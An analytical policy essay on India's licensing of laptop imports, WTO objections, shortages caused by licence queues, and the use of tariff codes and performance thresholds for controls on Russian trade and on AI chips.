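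Annual totals also can't show whether importers stocked up early. The government gave them almost three months' notice, so a firm that feared the licence could bring in its winter stock before 1 November. The total would be the same either way, because the notice period and the winter fall in the same financial year. Stocking-up would appear in the monthly figures as a rise in September and October followed by a fall in November, though some of that rise happens every year before Diwali, India's main shopping season.

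Diwali fell on 12 November in 2023, so shops could import most of their festival stock before anyone needed an authorisation, and the rule is unlikely to have raised prices much that season. India Today NE predicted in August that the measure would make these devices much cheaper to import. That prediction is hard to explain, because a licence adds paperwork and sometimes delay without lowering any cost.

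Large brands got their authorisations quickly, but India Seatrade News later reported that hardware makers were struggling with slow processing and heavy compliance requirements. Such reports don't give waiting times, so they can't show whether small importers waited longer than Apple did.

Local assembly did not replace imports. More than a year after the first notification, India Briefing's *India Extends IT Hardware Import Management System Until December 31, 2025* reported that over 90 per cent of laptops sold in India were imported, mostly from China. This is unsurprising, since the system approved nearly everything. The subsidy attracted many companies, and the government approved 27 of them in November 2023, but its effect is separate from that of the licence. At most, the threat of a stricter rule may have encouraged some of them to apply.

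Hindustan Times' *Meity revises ‘Made in India’ rules for govt IT hardware purchases* (2026) reports that India has since adopted new rules for public buyers of IT hardware, which reward local research, design and chip manufacturing as well as assembly. The change suggests that officials wanted more than factories that assemble imported parts. The rules don't apply to private buyers, so a student or a small business can still buy the cheapest machine.

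### Renewed each December

The system began as a temporary measure. In January 2024 an official told The Economic Times that the government would look at the import data in September and then decide what to do (*Decision on import management system for laptops, tablets*, 2024). The government has extended the system each time since.

| Announced | Authorisations end |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 30 September 2024 |
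| September 2024 | 31 December 2024 |
| 11 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| 17 December 2025 | 31 December 2026 |

When India extended its import management system in September 2024, it told importers to apply again for the period from January 2025, with guidelines to follow, according to Northeast Herald's *Centre extends import management system for laptops, IT hardware till Dec 31* (2024). Under the current terms, set out in DGFT's *Procedure for implementation of Import Management System* (2025), the application portal for 2026 opened on 22 December 2025 and closes on 15 December 2026. Every authorisation expires on the last day of the year, whenever DGFT issued it. By early December 2026, DGFT had apparently announced nothing for 2027, which is not unusual because its last two annual circulars came out in the middle of the month.

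Importers need a valid authorisation when goods clear customs. A container shipped from southern China takes two to three weeks to reach Mumbai, so one due in the first days of January may sail before the importer knows what permission it will need on arrival. The goods remain "restricted" even if DGFT publishes no new procedure, so traders have to rely on the government doing what it did the previous year.

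### Objections at the World Trade Organization

The main treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), bars members from restricting imports or exports by quota or licence. It has exceptions for purposes such as protecting health, preventing deceptive practices and protecting essential security. A separate agreement regulates import licensing procedures and distinguishes automatic licences, which a government must grant to every eligible applicant, from all others.

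| | Automatic | Non-automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | always, if the application is complete | at the government's discretion, under published rules |
| Longest processing time | 10 working days | 30 days, or 60 if officials consider all applications together |
| Typical purpose | statistics, monitoring | administering a quota or other restriction |

The distinction explains why Barthwal insisted that India was only monitoring. If officials approve every application within ten working days, the system is automatic and there is little ground for complaint. It is less clear that India's system meets the other conditions. Under the agreement, traders must be able to apply for an automatic licence on any working day before their goods clear customs, but India's portal closes for part of December. Governments should also, where practicable, publish a new licensing requirement 21 days before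 it takes effect, but the notification of 3 August took effect the same day.

The United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan raised India's licensing requirement at a WTO meeting in October 2023. American officials said that the surprise requirement made US firms "think twice about doing business in India", while China and Taiwan asked what the policy was for. Deccan Herald reports that South Korea thought the policy could create unnecessary trade barriers and asked India to reconsider. Two days after the meeting, the United States sent the import licensing committee written questions, listed under 18 October in the WTO's *Latest documents*. Fortune India reports that the United States asked about the policy's objective, whether India had consulted the public and whether it planned to license other products.

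India's reasons to the WTO for requiring licences included preventing deceptive practices, collecting trade statistics, protecting human, animal and plant life, and national security, according to India Seatrade News. Trade agreements recognise most of these as grounds for restrictions, but only statistics and security have an obvious connection with laptops. Collecting statistics would justify requiring a licence that is granted automatically, but not refusing one. The security exception could justify a refusal, but in 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, that a government cannot invoke it simply by saying so. India would have to link laptop imports to something like a war or an emergency in international relations.

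Objections to India's computer licensing continued after the initial alarm had passed. Hsiao's *China and Japan raise concern over Indian restrictions on imported PCs* reported that the two countries questioned the system in May 2024. The US government's annual report on trade barriers that year called India's use of quantitative restrictions "opaque and unpredictable", according to Outlook Business' *US Continues To Raise Concerns With India On Import Regime* (2024). The next year's edition repeated exporters' complaint that India had not consulted them. India's computer licensing was still one of twelve concerns on the import licensing committee's agenda on 4 June 2026, according to Freight News' *Experience sharing on transparency in spotlight at import licensing committee meeting* (2026).

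GATT's ban also covers export licences, which puts American officials in a slightly awkward position. The United States relies on the security exception for its own controls on AI chips, and China challenged those controls at the WTO in December 2022.

### The promise to Washington

In February 2026, as part of a wider trade deal with the United States, India agreed to "eliminate restrictive import licensing procedures" that delay or limit sales of American information and communication technology goods (Ministry of Commerce and Industry, *United States-India Joint Statement*, 2026). The two governments also said they would greatly increase trade in graphics processors and other data-centre equipment.

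The promise is part of an interim agreement that the governments have not yet signed. Negotiators had to start again after the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the American side of the bargain rested. Financial Express' *India-US trade deal* (2026) described the first part of the deal as unsigned in mid-November. On 3 December India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, still spoke of finalising it "in the near future", according to The New Indian Express' *US largely puts tariff framework in place, says Goyal* (2026).

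Even a signed agreement might change little for laptops:

- The commitment concerns licensing that is "restrictive". India can reply that its system approves applications promptly and restricts nobody.
- It covers American goods. Most laptops sold in India under American brands come from Chinese factories, and the joint statement promises rules of origin that keep the benefits mainly for the United States and India. On an ordinary reading, a Dell laptop made in China is a Chinese product.
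- WTO members must normally give every other member the same import formalities. To free only American computers from licensing, India would need a full free-trade agreement with the United States that covered substantially all trade between them. The simpler course would be to drop the authorisation for everyone.

The New Indian Express expects the terms to help American exporters of laptops and tablets, and reports fears that they could hurt Indian electronics manufacturing. Both effects depend on the authorisation having restricted imports, and the import figures show little sign that it did. The commitment would matter more if India later began refusing applications.

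### How a queue produces a shortage

A licensing requirement can empty the shops even if the government intends to approve every application, because goods cannot enter while importers wait for their licences. Suppose an importer sells 1,000 laptops a week, receives 1,000 a week by sea and keeps four weeks' stock. If a requirement begins without notice and each licence takes ten weeks, the importer will run out of laptops at least six weeks before its first licence arrives.

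1. In weeks 1 to 4 the importer sells its stock. New deliveries wait at the port.
2. In weeks 5 to 10 it has nothing to sell. Customers who wanted 6,000 laptops postpone the purchase, go elsewhere or pay more to a rival that has some left.
3. At the end of week 10 the licence arrives, and 10,000 laptops leave the port at once.

The government has refused nothing, and the importer has brought in 52,000 laptops by the end of the year, as it would have without the rule. The trade statistics for the year therefore look normal, although customers went without for six weeks. The number of missing sales is the weekly sales multiplied by the difference between the delay and the stock:

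shortage = 1,000 × (10 − 4) = 6,000

If the delay is shorter than the stock lasts, there is no shortage. Notice works the same way as stock, because the importer can apply for a licence and bring in extra goods before the rule begins. India's deferral therefore mattered a great deal. The importer in the example would have run out in September 2023 under the original notification, but the amended one gave it until November to prepare.

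The delay depends on how quickly the licensing office can decide applications. Suppose it can decide ten a day and 400 importers apply on the first day. The last of them waits 40 working days, or eight weeks. If eight new applications then arrive each day, the backlog shrinks by only two a day and takes 200 working days to clear. An office with enough staff for normal times can therefore have a backlog for most of a year after licensing starts suddenly.

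Mistakes in the paperwork make this much worse. If officials return a third of the applications for missing documents and each rejoins the queue, officials making the same ten decisions a day complete fewer than seven cases. With eight new applications arriving each day, the queue keeps growing. Importers who see it lengthen apply earlier and request more than they need as a precaution, which adds to the load.

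A steady delay does less harm than the sudden one did, once everyone has adjusted. If goods still wait ten weeks for their licence, an importer selling 1,000 laptops a week must finance 10,000 more laptops in stock, worth $5 million at $500 each. At 10 per cent interest, that costs $500,000 a year, or just under $10 per laptop sold. Buyers would hardly notice an extra $10, whereas the sudden delay would leave them without laptops for six weeks.

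India's authorisation keeps the delay short because one application can cover a year of shipments, so an importer waits once, before the goods sail, instead of at every port call. But all authorisations expire on the same day, which means the whole industry has to renew at once. If DGFT let each authorisation run for twelve months from its date of issue, applications would be spread across the year.

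### Indonesia's containers

Indonesia's trade ministry issued Regulation 36 in December 2023, and its main provisions took effect on 10 March 2024. The regulation tightened import approvals for a long list of goods, including electronics, clothing, shoes, steel and cosmetics. It also limited what travellers could bring home, which caused such an outcry among migrant workers that the government withdrew most of those limits within weeks.

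For many goods, importers in Indonesia needed two permissions. The industry ministry first had to issue a technical recommendation, based partly on whether local factories could supply the product, and only then could the trade ministry approve the import. Delays at the two ministries could therefore add up.

By the middle of May about 17,300 containers were waiting at Tanjung Priok, Jakarta's port, and 9,100 at Tanjung Perak in Surabaya. Factories were short of imported materials, so the rule was hurting some of the manufacturers it was supposed to protect. On 17 May, after a cabinet meeting, the government issued Regulation 8 of 2024, which dropped the technical recommendation requirement for several groups of goods, including electronics, and let the containers through.

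The two ministries blamed each other. The industry ministry said it had rejected only a handful of applications and returned many because documents were missing. Such returns can create a shortage even when officials don't intend to refuse anyone. The industry ministry also pointed out that the trade ministry had issued far fewer approvals than it had received recommendations. Neither ministry's figures count computers separately, and most of the containers probably held other goods.

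Indonesian textile makers, who had wanted the tighter rules, later blamed their relaxation for factory closures. India reversed its rule more easily because it did so within a day, before any factory had invested in response to it.

### Brazil's closed market

Brazil tried to prevent computer imports, whereas India mostly counted them. In the late 1970s Brazil's military government reserved the minicomputer market, and later the microcomputer market, for Brazilian-owned companies. A special secretariat for informatics had to approve imports of computers and many of their parts, and it normally refused if a Brazilian company made something similar. Foreign firms could not avoid these limits by building factories in Brazil. IBM went on making large mainframes there but could not sell its personal computer. In 1984 Brazil's Congress put the policy into law for eight years.

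The reserve created a Brazilian industry that sold copies of the Apple II and the IBM PC, as well as equipment for banks, some of which was very good. But its customers faced higher prices and had older machines, and many of them bought smuggled parts and computers. The secretariat also refused at first to register Microsoft's MS-DOS because it said a Brazilian company had an equivalent, which helped bring the United States close to imposing trade sanctions in 1987.

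Prices are hard to compare across countries because the machines differ. The economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein therefore estimated how much buyers paid for each feature of a microcomputer, such as its processor and memory, and used these estimates to compare the prices of equivalent machines in Brazil and abroad. They found that Brazil's quality-adjusted prices fell quickly during the 1980s, but that its industry did not catch up with the international market.

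A lag of this kind is expensive when prices fall quickly. Suppose the price of computing falls by 25 per cent a year everywhere, and the protected market runs three years behind. Its buyers then pay 1 ÷ 0.75³, or about 2.4 times the world price, even though local makers improve as fast as anyone else. If prices fell by only 5 per cent a year, the same lag would make them pay about 17 per cent more than the world price. Protection intended to give local companies time to learn therefore raises prices much more for computers than it would for, say, furniture.

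Brazil's over-inclusion differed from India's. Every bank, university and small business in Brazil that needed a computer paid for a policy meant to build an industry, and Brazil had no equivalent of India's one laptop by post. The reserve ended in October 1992. Foreign makers entered the market, and several Brazilian companies closed or became their partners. Itautec, which belonged to the owners of one of the country's largest banks, went on making personal computers for another twenty years.

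## How well do tariff codes work for controlling exports of chips and servers?

India used customs codes to license computer imports. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have used the same codes to keep goods out of Russia, including processors, memory and servers. The codes suited an embargo on a whole country at war, but they work much less well for controlling AI chips, which share their codes with office computers. When the US government wanted to tax two particular AI chips in January 2026, it had to add a technical test to the codes.

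### Why officials use codes

Every customs declaration carries a Harmonized System code, and the first six digits mean the same thing across countries. A Turkish official can therefore match a German export to a Turkish import without the datasheet and training needed to apply export classification 3A090. Banks and freight companies can also check the code on an invoice.

Tariff codes can also identify goods that have no technical entry on a control list. In the US, items that are subject to the export rules but not on the control list, such as ordinary capacitors and ball bearings, are labeled EAR99. A government that wants to stop exports of these goods needs another way to describe them, and the customs code is usually the only description that every trader already uses.

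Tariff codes change slowly. The World Customs Organization last revised them in 2022 and will next revise them in 2028. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's data-centre chips become about eighteen times as fast in six years.

### Fifty codes for Russia

The *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (BIS, 2024) contains 50 six-digit tariff codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The United States shares the list with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The first version, in July 2023, had 38 codes, and BIS later added seven more, including bearings for heavy vehicles. The current list has four tiers, but some studies count six because two of the tiers have two parts each.

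The table shows seven of the codes. The last column gives typical civilian goods.

| Code | Tier | Covers | Civilian goods in the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | 1 | Processors and controllers | the control chip in a washing machine |
| 8542.32 | 1 | Memory chips | memory for phones |
| 8517.62 | 2 | Network equipment | home Wi-Fi routers |
| 8532.24 | 2 | Multilayer ceramic capacitors | hundreds in every smartphone |
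| 8471.50 | 3.A | Computer processing units | office desktops and servers |
| 8504.40 | 3.A | Static converters | phone chargers |
| 8482.10 | 3.B | Ball bearings | skateboard wheels |

BIS acknowledges that the nine codes in the top two tiers have "extensive commercial applications". It also lists 27 technical classifications that occur within the 50 codes, including 3A090. None of the 27 is in category 4, which covers computers, although 8471.50 is a tariff code for computers.

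The high-priority list shows companies and officials where to look hardest, mostly in trade with countries other than Russia, but does not itself ban anything. The licence requirement for Russia comes from other rules, some of which also work by customs code. In June 2024 BIS added 522 codes to one of them, nearly a tenth of the roughly 5,600 in the whole system. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted* explains that BIS advised exporters of goods under the nine top codes on what information to request from customers, and supplied a sample form for customers to sign. The European Commission also expects customs agencies in partner countries to use the codes against evasion, according to its text reproduced in Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items*. An honest buyer of capacitors in Armenia may therefore have to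 fill in a form, but can still get the goods.

Governments accepted this much over-inclusion partly because Russian missiles and drones contain ordinary commercial parts. A controller chip that guides a drone may be identical to one that runs a washing machine, so a technical test could not separate them. BIS also wanted the 2024 additions to weaken Russian industry in general and to "expand the economic impact" of the controls, so it largely intended to keep machine parts from Russian factories.

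The cost to exporters was small as well. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, found that Russia had always bought a nearly negligible share of these countries' exports of the listed goods. Estonia, Latvia and a few other neighbours depended on Russian customers much more. China buys a large share, so banning exports to China under the same 50 codes would cut off a major market for washing-machine chips as well as AI chips.

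### What happened to Russian imports

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its imports of the listed goods fell to well under half their earlier average. Chinese suppliers restored some of the trade from late 2022, but Risinger and colleagues find that total imports remained down by more than half in value for an extended period, and probably by more in volume.

An earlier study from the same institute, KSE Institute (2024), found a much smaller effect, with imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent below the level before sanctions. Most of the gap probably comes from the different trade records used. The 2024 study used Russian customs records, which show what arrived. Russia no longer publishes such data by product, and the unofficial copies have been incomplete since 2023, so the newer work adds up what other countries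 report exporting to Russia. Those reports can miss goods that leave Germany for Turkey and then continue to Russia. Risinger and colleagues say that their method "systematically undercounts" evasion, so the fall in 2023 was probably closer to the smaller estimate, though the effect in later years is less clear.

When prices rise, the quantity of goods imported can fall by more than spending does. If Russia spent 10 per cent less and paid 50 per cent more per item, it received 60 per cent of the earlier quantity (0.9 ÷ 1.5).

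Because the controls on Russia cover whole codes, a chip maker cannot design a product just below the line, as Nvidia did with the H20. Russian buyers changed suppliers and routes instead:

- China's share of the listed goods rose from 25 to 30 per cent before the war to 75 to 85 per cent. For static converters it reached 95 per cent in 2025.
- Hong Kong took over from European suppliers of processors. Before the war most top-tier chips came through the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month. That figure jumped to $63 million in December 2021, apparently because Russian buyers were stocking up.
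- India's exports of goods in tier 3.A went from $1 million to $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A month later they were back to $7 million, after a US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about financing the trade.
- Malaysia's shipments of bearings, optical parts and similar goods reached $20 million in August 2024 and were under $1 million in most months of 2025.

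Chinese factories could replace European power converters but did not replace the processors. Many of the chips arriving from Hong Kong are probably Western products resold at a higher price, and the quantities barely made up for the loss of Dutch trade alone. Controls based on tariff codes therefore reduced the supply of chips and sent them by a longer route, but the chips were much the same.

Prices are harder to interpret. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in the July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that Russia paid China about 300 per cent more for listed goods in 2025 than China's other customers did. Yet across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war. Both can be true because the benchmarks differ. If China sells a part to most customers for $4, the world price is $12, and Russia pays China $16, then Russia pays 300 per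 cent more than China's other customers but only 33 per cent more than the world price. Russia also bought network and radio equipment from non-Chinese suppliers at a discount, which lowered the overall figure.

Some of the 300 per cent may also reflect how broad the tariff codes are. One code covers both a ten-cent controller and a processor costing hundreds of dollars, so the average price rises if Russian buyers choose better chips, even if each chip's price stays the same. Risinger and Hilgenstock mention this as a possible explanation for the premium that Russia already paid in 2021, and they do not claim that the controls caused the later rise. Their strongest evidence of a true mark-up comes from computer-controlled machine tools. Russia had bought nearly all of these from countries that now ban the sale, and the premium on Chinese ones rose from a modest level to nearly 300 per cent.

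### What a declaration leaves out

All these figures are based on what exporters declare, and some countries do not publish that data. The United Arab Emirates reports no trade by product, although KSE had traced about 5 per cent of Russia's listed imports to it in 2023. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Other possible transit points do report, but they import so much for their own use that shipments to Russia cannot be distinguished in the totals. Risinger and colleagues consider it impossible to detect re-exports through China from trade data.

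A tariff code also cannot show who will use the goods. Exports of network equipment to Russia's partners in the Eurasian customs union rose after 2022, mainly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. Either a Kazakh phone company modernising its network or a trader sending routers on to Moscow could produce that pattern.

Traders choose the codes themselves, and the correct code is sometimes debatable. Customs authorities have classified graphics cards under both 8471.80, which covers units of a computer, and 8473.30, which covers computer parts. Only 8471.80 is on the high-priority list. A dishonest trader can also declare a code for harmless goods and hope that nobody inspects the shipment.

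Opening a shipment may not reveal a false declaration. Smugglers have used dummy data-centre servers to disguise American graphics chips bound for China, so an inspector could find a machine that matched its paperwork. Trade statistics for processors also leave out chips shipped inside other goods. A processor soldered to a circuit board is recorded under the board's code, and one inside a server under the server's.

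### A code with a technical test attached

On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips from all countries, effective the next day, under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a three-step test.

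1. The product must fall under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30. These codes cover processing units, other computer units and computer parts. Laptops have a different code and drop out here.
2. It must be, or contain, a logic chip in one of two bands. The first is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200.
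3. The importer must not qualify for an exemption. There are seven, for large US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add others.

The TPP definition is almost word for word that of 3A090. The test adds memory bandwidth, which 3A090 does not use, and much of the outcome depends on it. The table shows the second step applied to six products, using their makers' published figures.

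| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | In a band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | No, memory too slow |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 NVL (plug-in card) | about 13,400 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| AMD MI300X | 20,912 | 5,300 | No, memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

The performance bands in the Section 232 semiconductor tariff in effect cover two products. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the White House fact sheet described the tariff as applying to "the NVIDIA H200 and AMD MI325X". A minimum performance threshold would also have covered the faster B200. Gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 fall under the same tariff codes but are far too slow for either band.

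The export rules explain the choice of these two chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says that the case-by-case review introduced that same week lets exporters apply to sell such chips to China only after an independent laboratory has tested them in the United States. Because the chips are made abroad, they must be imported for testing, and the tariff then collects the 25 per cent that Trump had said the government would take from the sales. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can normally claim on goods they later export. That exclusion would be odd in a tariff meant to protect American factories, but this tariff works as a fee on exports, and exporters could otherwise claim the fee back.

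The design avoids over-inclusion very effectively, since almost no ordinary hardware is charged the duty. But anyone importing goods under the three codes must declare whether the tariff applies. The codes include motherboards, memory modules and office servers, so most people who make this declaration have never handled an H200. CBP, the US customs agency, published its filing instructions only a day before the duty began. Specialists can confuse the codes too. White & Case's summary describes 8471.50 as parts and accessories, which is the description of 8473.30.

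Chipmakers can easily move products outside such narrow bands. AMD could take the MI325X out of its band by cutting the chip's rated speed by 0.6 per cent, a change customers would not notice. The H200 NVL is already outside, according to Nvidia's published figures, although it has the same memory speed as the standard H200. Processors not mounted on a board also fall outside the tariff because they belong to 8542.31, which the proclamation does not name. A company that used any of these routes would still need an export licence for China. The government could refuse the licence or redraw the bands, and that threat probably protects the tariff better than its wording does.

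The exemptions depend on what the importer plans to do with the chips, and White & Case notes that the instructions do not explain how to prove it. The exemption for a "U.S. data center" covers only sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI. At 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, that load equals nearly 10,000 servers, or 78,000 chips. An established regional cloud company that imports 1,000 H200s at $25,000 each falls far short, and on a literal reading owes $6.25 million unless another exemption fits. White & Case still thinks the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country, which was evidently the intention.

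The tariff was still in place in late August, when Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reported that the Commerce Department had not published the data-centre market review due on 1 July, which the president can use to change the tariff. Stan also cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large cloud companies, that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year. The annex already covers a server if it contains a qualifying chip, although Stan suggests that only a later tariff would reach whole servers.

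The United States has been preparing a broader chip tariff since January. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that it would be "targeted" and would spare companies that manufacture in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Taiwan's economy ministry said on 26 November that Washington had not yet put the tariff forward, according to UDN's *美232半導體關稅？* (2026). If the tariff applies to whole tariff codes without a technical test, it will cover every imported desktop and motherboard.

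### Counting AI chips in trade statistics

Tariff codes alone don't separate AI chips from other hardware, which is a problem both for customs officers and for researchers tracking where AI chips go. The US tariff schedule needs a separate heading, 9903.79.02, for goods that fall under the three codes but fail the technical test. A ranking of countries by imports of "advanced AI chips", such as the one that puts Malaysia and Thailand in the top ten, also counts office servers and spare parts if it relies on customs codes alone.

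Analysts can narrow the count by looking at prices. An AI server with eight H100s costs around $300,000, against perhaps $2,000 for a desktop or small office server. Suppose a country normally imports 10,000 small machines under 8471.50 for $20 million, and one year also imports 100 AI servers for $30 million. The total value rises to two and a half times its usual level while the number of machines rises 1 per cent, which is a strong hint that the country bought AI servers. But it would report the same figures if it had bought 10,100 better-equipped office servers at an average of about $4,950 each. The method works well for a sudden large purchase in a small market and badly in a country that buys many servers of every kind.

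It also needs a count of machines. Many countries report only weight for some goods, and Risinger and Hilgenstock had item counts for about 76 per cent of the value of the trade they studied. Boards are more difficult than servers because tariff code 8473.30 covers both a $30,000 accelerator and a $30 computer case, and trade in both is reported in the same total.

Customs records have one advantage over company accounts because they record where goods cross a border, whereas Nvidia reports some sales by billing address. If they showed Malaysia importing many expensive servers and then exporting similar ones to China, the pattern would be worth investigating, even though it could not prove that the servers contained H100s.

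Governments could get better figures from declarations they already collect. Importers into the United States must now separate H200s and MI325Xs from everything else in the three codes and state which exemption they claim, so the customs agency could publish totals for both chips by use. Other countries could create a line for servers that fall under 4A090 by adding their own digits after the first six, as India does to tell mainframes from small computers. Customs officers would then need the chip's TPP to check the declaration.

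## Where should a performance threshold be set, and how should it change?

The American tariff on the H200 works only because its drafters added a technical test to three broad customs codes. Whoever writes such a test has to choose a property to measure, pick a number and decide who may change it. BIS has revised its controls on AI chips every year since 2022, but the speed and density limits in 3A090 have not changed since October 2023. Since then, the TPP of Nvidia's fastest chip has risen from about 16,000 to about 140,000. The second figure is for Rubin, which went on sale in 2026 and which Nvidia rates at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training (35,000 × 4 = 140,000).

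### Which property to measure

The property a threshold should measure depends on what the control is for. Peak speed matters most for training a model and memory bandwidth for running one, as the H20 showed. BIS is now concerned with both, yet 3A090 still has no memory test for processors.

Limits on different chip properties also become outdated at different rates. At the doubling times that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, peak speed rises about elevenfold in five years and memory bandwidth less than threefold, so a limit on memory bandwidth should need revising less often. Consumer chips can still reach such a limit. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1,792 gigabytes a second, 78 per cent faster than the RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched a little over two years earlier.

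Density is a proxy for how modern a chip is, but designers can lower it by giving more of the die to cache, the small, fast memory built into the chip. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official explained in November 2023 that the density calculation counts the whole area of a logic die, including its caches. Adding cache is expensive, but it also helps the chip run models.

Congress may soon add limits on memory and link bandwidth. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would keep the current speed and density limits for China and a few other countries. It would also cover any data-centre chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of link bandwidth, or 1,700 of the two together. Without the combined limit, a designer could sell a chip with 1,399 of memory bandwidth and 1,099 of link bandwidth, nearly 2,500 in total. Reuters reported in August 2025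 that BIS had used the same memory limit in its April letter to Nvidia, and that Nvidia's next server card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second.

Each added test catches a different kind of ordinary hardware. AMD's newest server processors, which run websites and databases, read memory at up to 1,600 gigabytes a second, so the bill needs its exemption for central processing units. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, a chip that directs traffic between servers, moves 6,400 gigabytes a second in each direction. The bill may cover it, depending on whether the small processors inside it count as "digital processing units", a term the draft does not define.

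### "Either" tests and "both" tests

A rule with several limits must also specify how they combine. A chip needs a licence under an "either" test if it reaches any one of the limits, and under a "both" test only if it reaches all of them. The table applies each test to six Nvidia products, using limits of 4,800 for TPP and 1,400 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth.

| Product | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Covered by "either"? | Covered by "both"? |
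|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 (gaming) | about 3,600 | 960 | No | No |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 1,008 | Yes | No |
| L40S (data centre) | about 5,860 | 864 | Yes | No |
| H20 (data centre) | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| H200 (data centre) | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 (data centre) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |

The "both" test releases the gaming cards, but also the H20 and the L40S. A seller can escape it by weakening whichever property its customers value least, as Nvidia did in 2022 when it slowed the A800's links. The "either" test catches both data-centre chips, but also the RTX 4090. A speed limit that covered the L40S and released the RTX 4090 would have to lie in the narrow gap between 5,285 and about 5,860, and the next gaming card, the RTX 5090, would exceed it anyway. BIS relied on its marketing test to distinguish such products.

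Under the January 2026 rule on the H200, an exporter gets the lenient review only if the chip is below the ceilings on both speed and memory. A chip that reaches either ceiling stays under the presumption of denial.

### A fixed number, a foreign rival or the newest chip

A regulator can set a fixed performance limit. It can instead tie the limit to the best chip buyers can get from makers outside the United States, much as the 1995 Stanford study proposed for computers. Or it can keep the limit a set distance behind the newest American chip, measured in years or as a fraction of its speed. The table shows the TPP limit each method would have given and the chip that sets it.

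| December of | Fixed | Best Chinese chip on sale | Nvidia's best of three years earlier | A tenth of Nvidia's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,800 | 4,096 (Ascend 910) | 2,000 (V100) | 1,582 (H100) |
| 2023 | 4,800 | about 6,200 (Ascend 910B) | 4,992 (A100) | 1,582 (H100) |
| 2025 | 4,800 | 12,500 (Ascend 910C) | 15,824 (H100) | 5,400 (B300) |
| 2026 | 4,800 | 12,500 (Ascend 910C) | 15,824 (H100) | 14,000 (Rubin) |

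In 2022, a limit set at a tenth of the performance of Nvidia's best chip would have been the strictest of the four rules, and BIS's fixed limit the loosest. By December 2026, BIS's limit is the strictest and the three-year rule is the loosest. All three moving limits are now well above the RTX 5090's performance of about 6,700, so they would not restrict any gaming card, while BIS's limit still covers the RTX 5090. The three-year rule would also have let China buy the H100 from October 2025, when that chip had been on sale for three years.

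Under that rule, the limit moves in jumps, because Nvidia replaces its chips about every two years. It would have stayed at 4,992 for more than two years and then tripled. A formula would raise the limit more smoothly. If BIS had doubled its October 2022 limit of 4,800 every 1.43 years, the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the limit would now be about 36,000, and China could buy the B200.

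Relative limits are also more sensitive to how performance is measured. Nvidia advertises 50 quadrillion operations a second for Rubin when it runs models, a figure that depends on compressing the data. If BIS counted that figure, a limit set at a tenth of Nvidia's best chip would be 20,000 instead of 14,000. A generous rating for the best chip therefore raises a relative limit for every company, whereas under a fixed limit it can only push that company's own chip over the limit.

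If the limit were tied to foreign chips, officials would have to decide which chips count and how many units make a chip "available". If Huawei obtained the parts for the 910C illegally from Taiwan and Korea, as the chairman of the House Select Committee on China argues, then a limit of 12,500 would reward the evasion. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of only 8,000, so a rule that counted only chips made in China would give a lower limit. Officials would need detailed information to make these decisions. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June calls for an assessment of the speed, memory, links, power efficiency, manufacturing process, cost and yield of chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

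Hawks in Washington object that a threshold set relative to Chinese chips would rise as those chips improved, so each advance by Huawei would let its competitors in China buy a better Nvidia chip. A threshold set at a fixed lag behind the newest American chip has a similar fault, because it rises whether or not the threat has changed. If a TPP of 5,000 was dangerous in Chinese hands in 2022, it is hard to see why the release of Nvidia's Rubin chips should make it safe.

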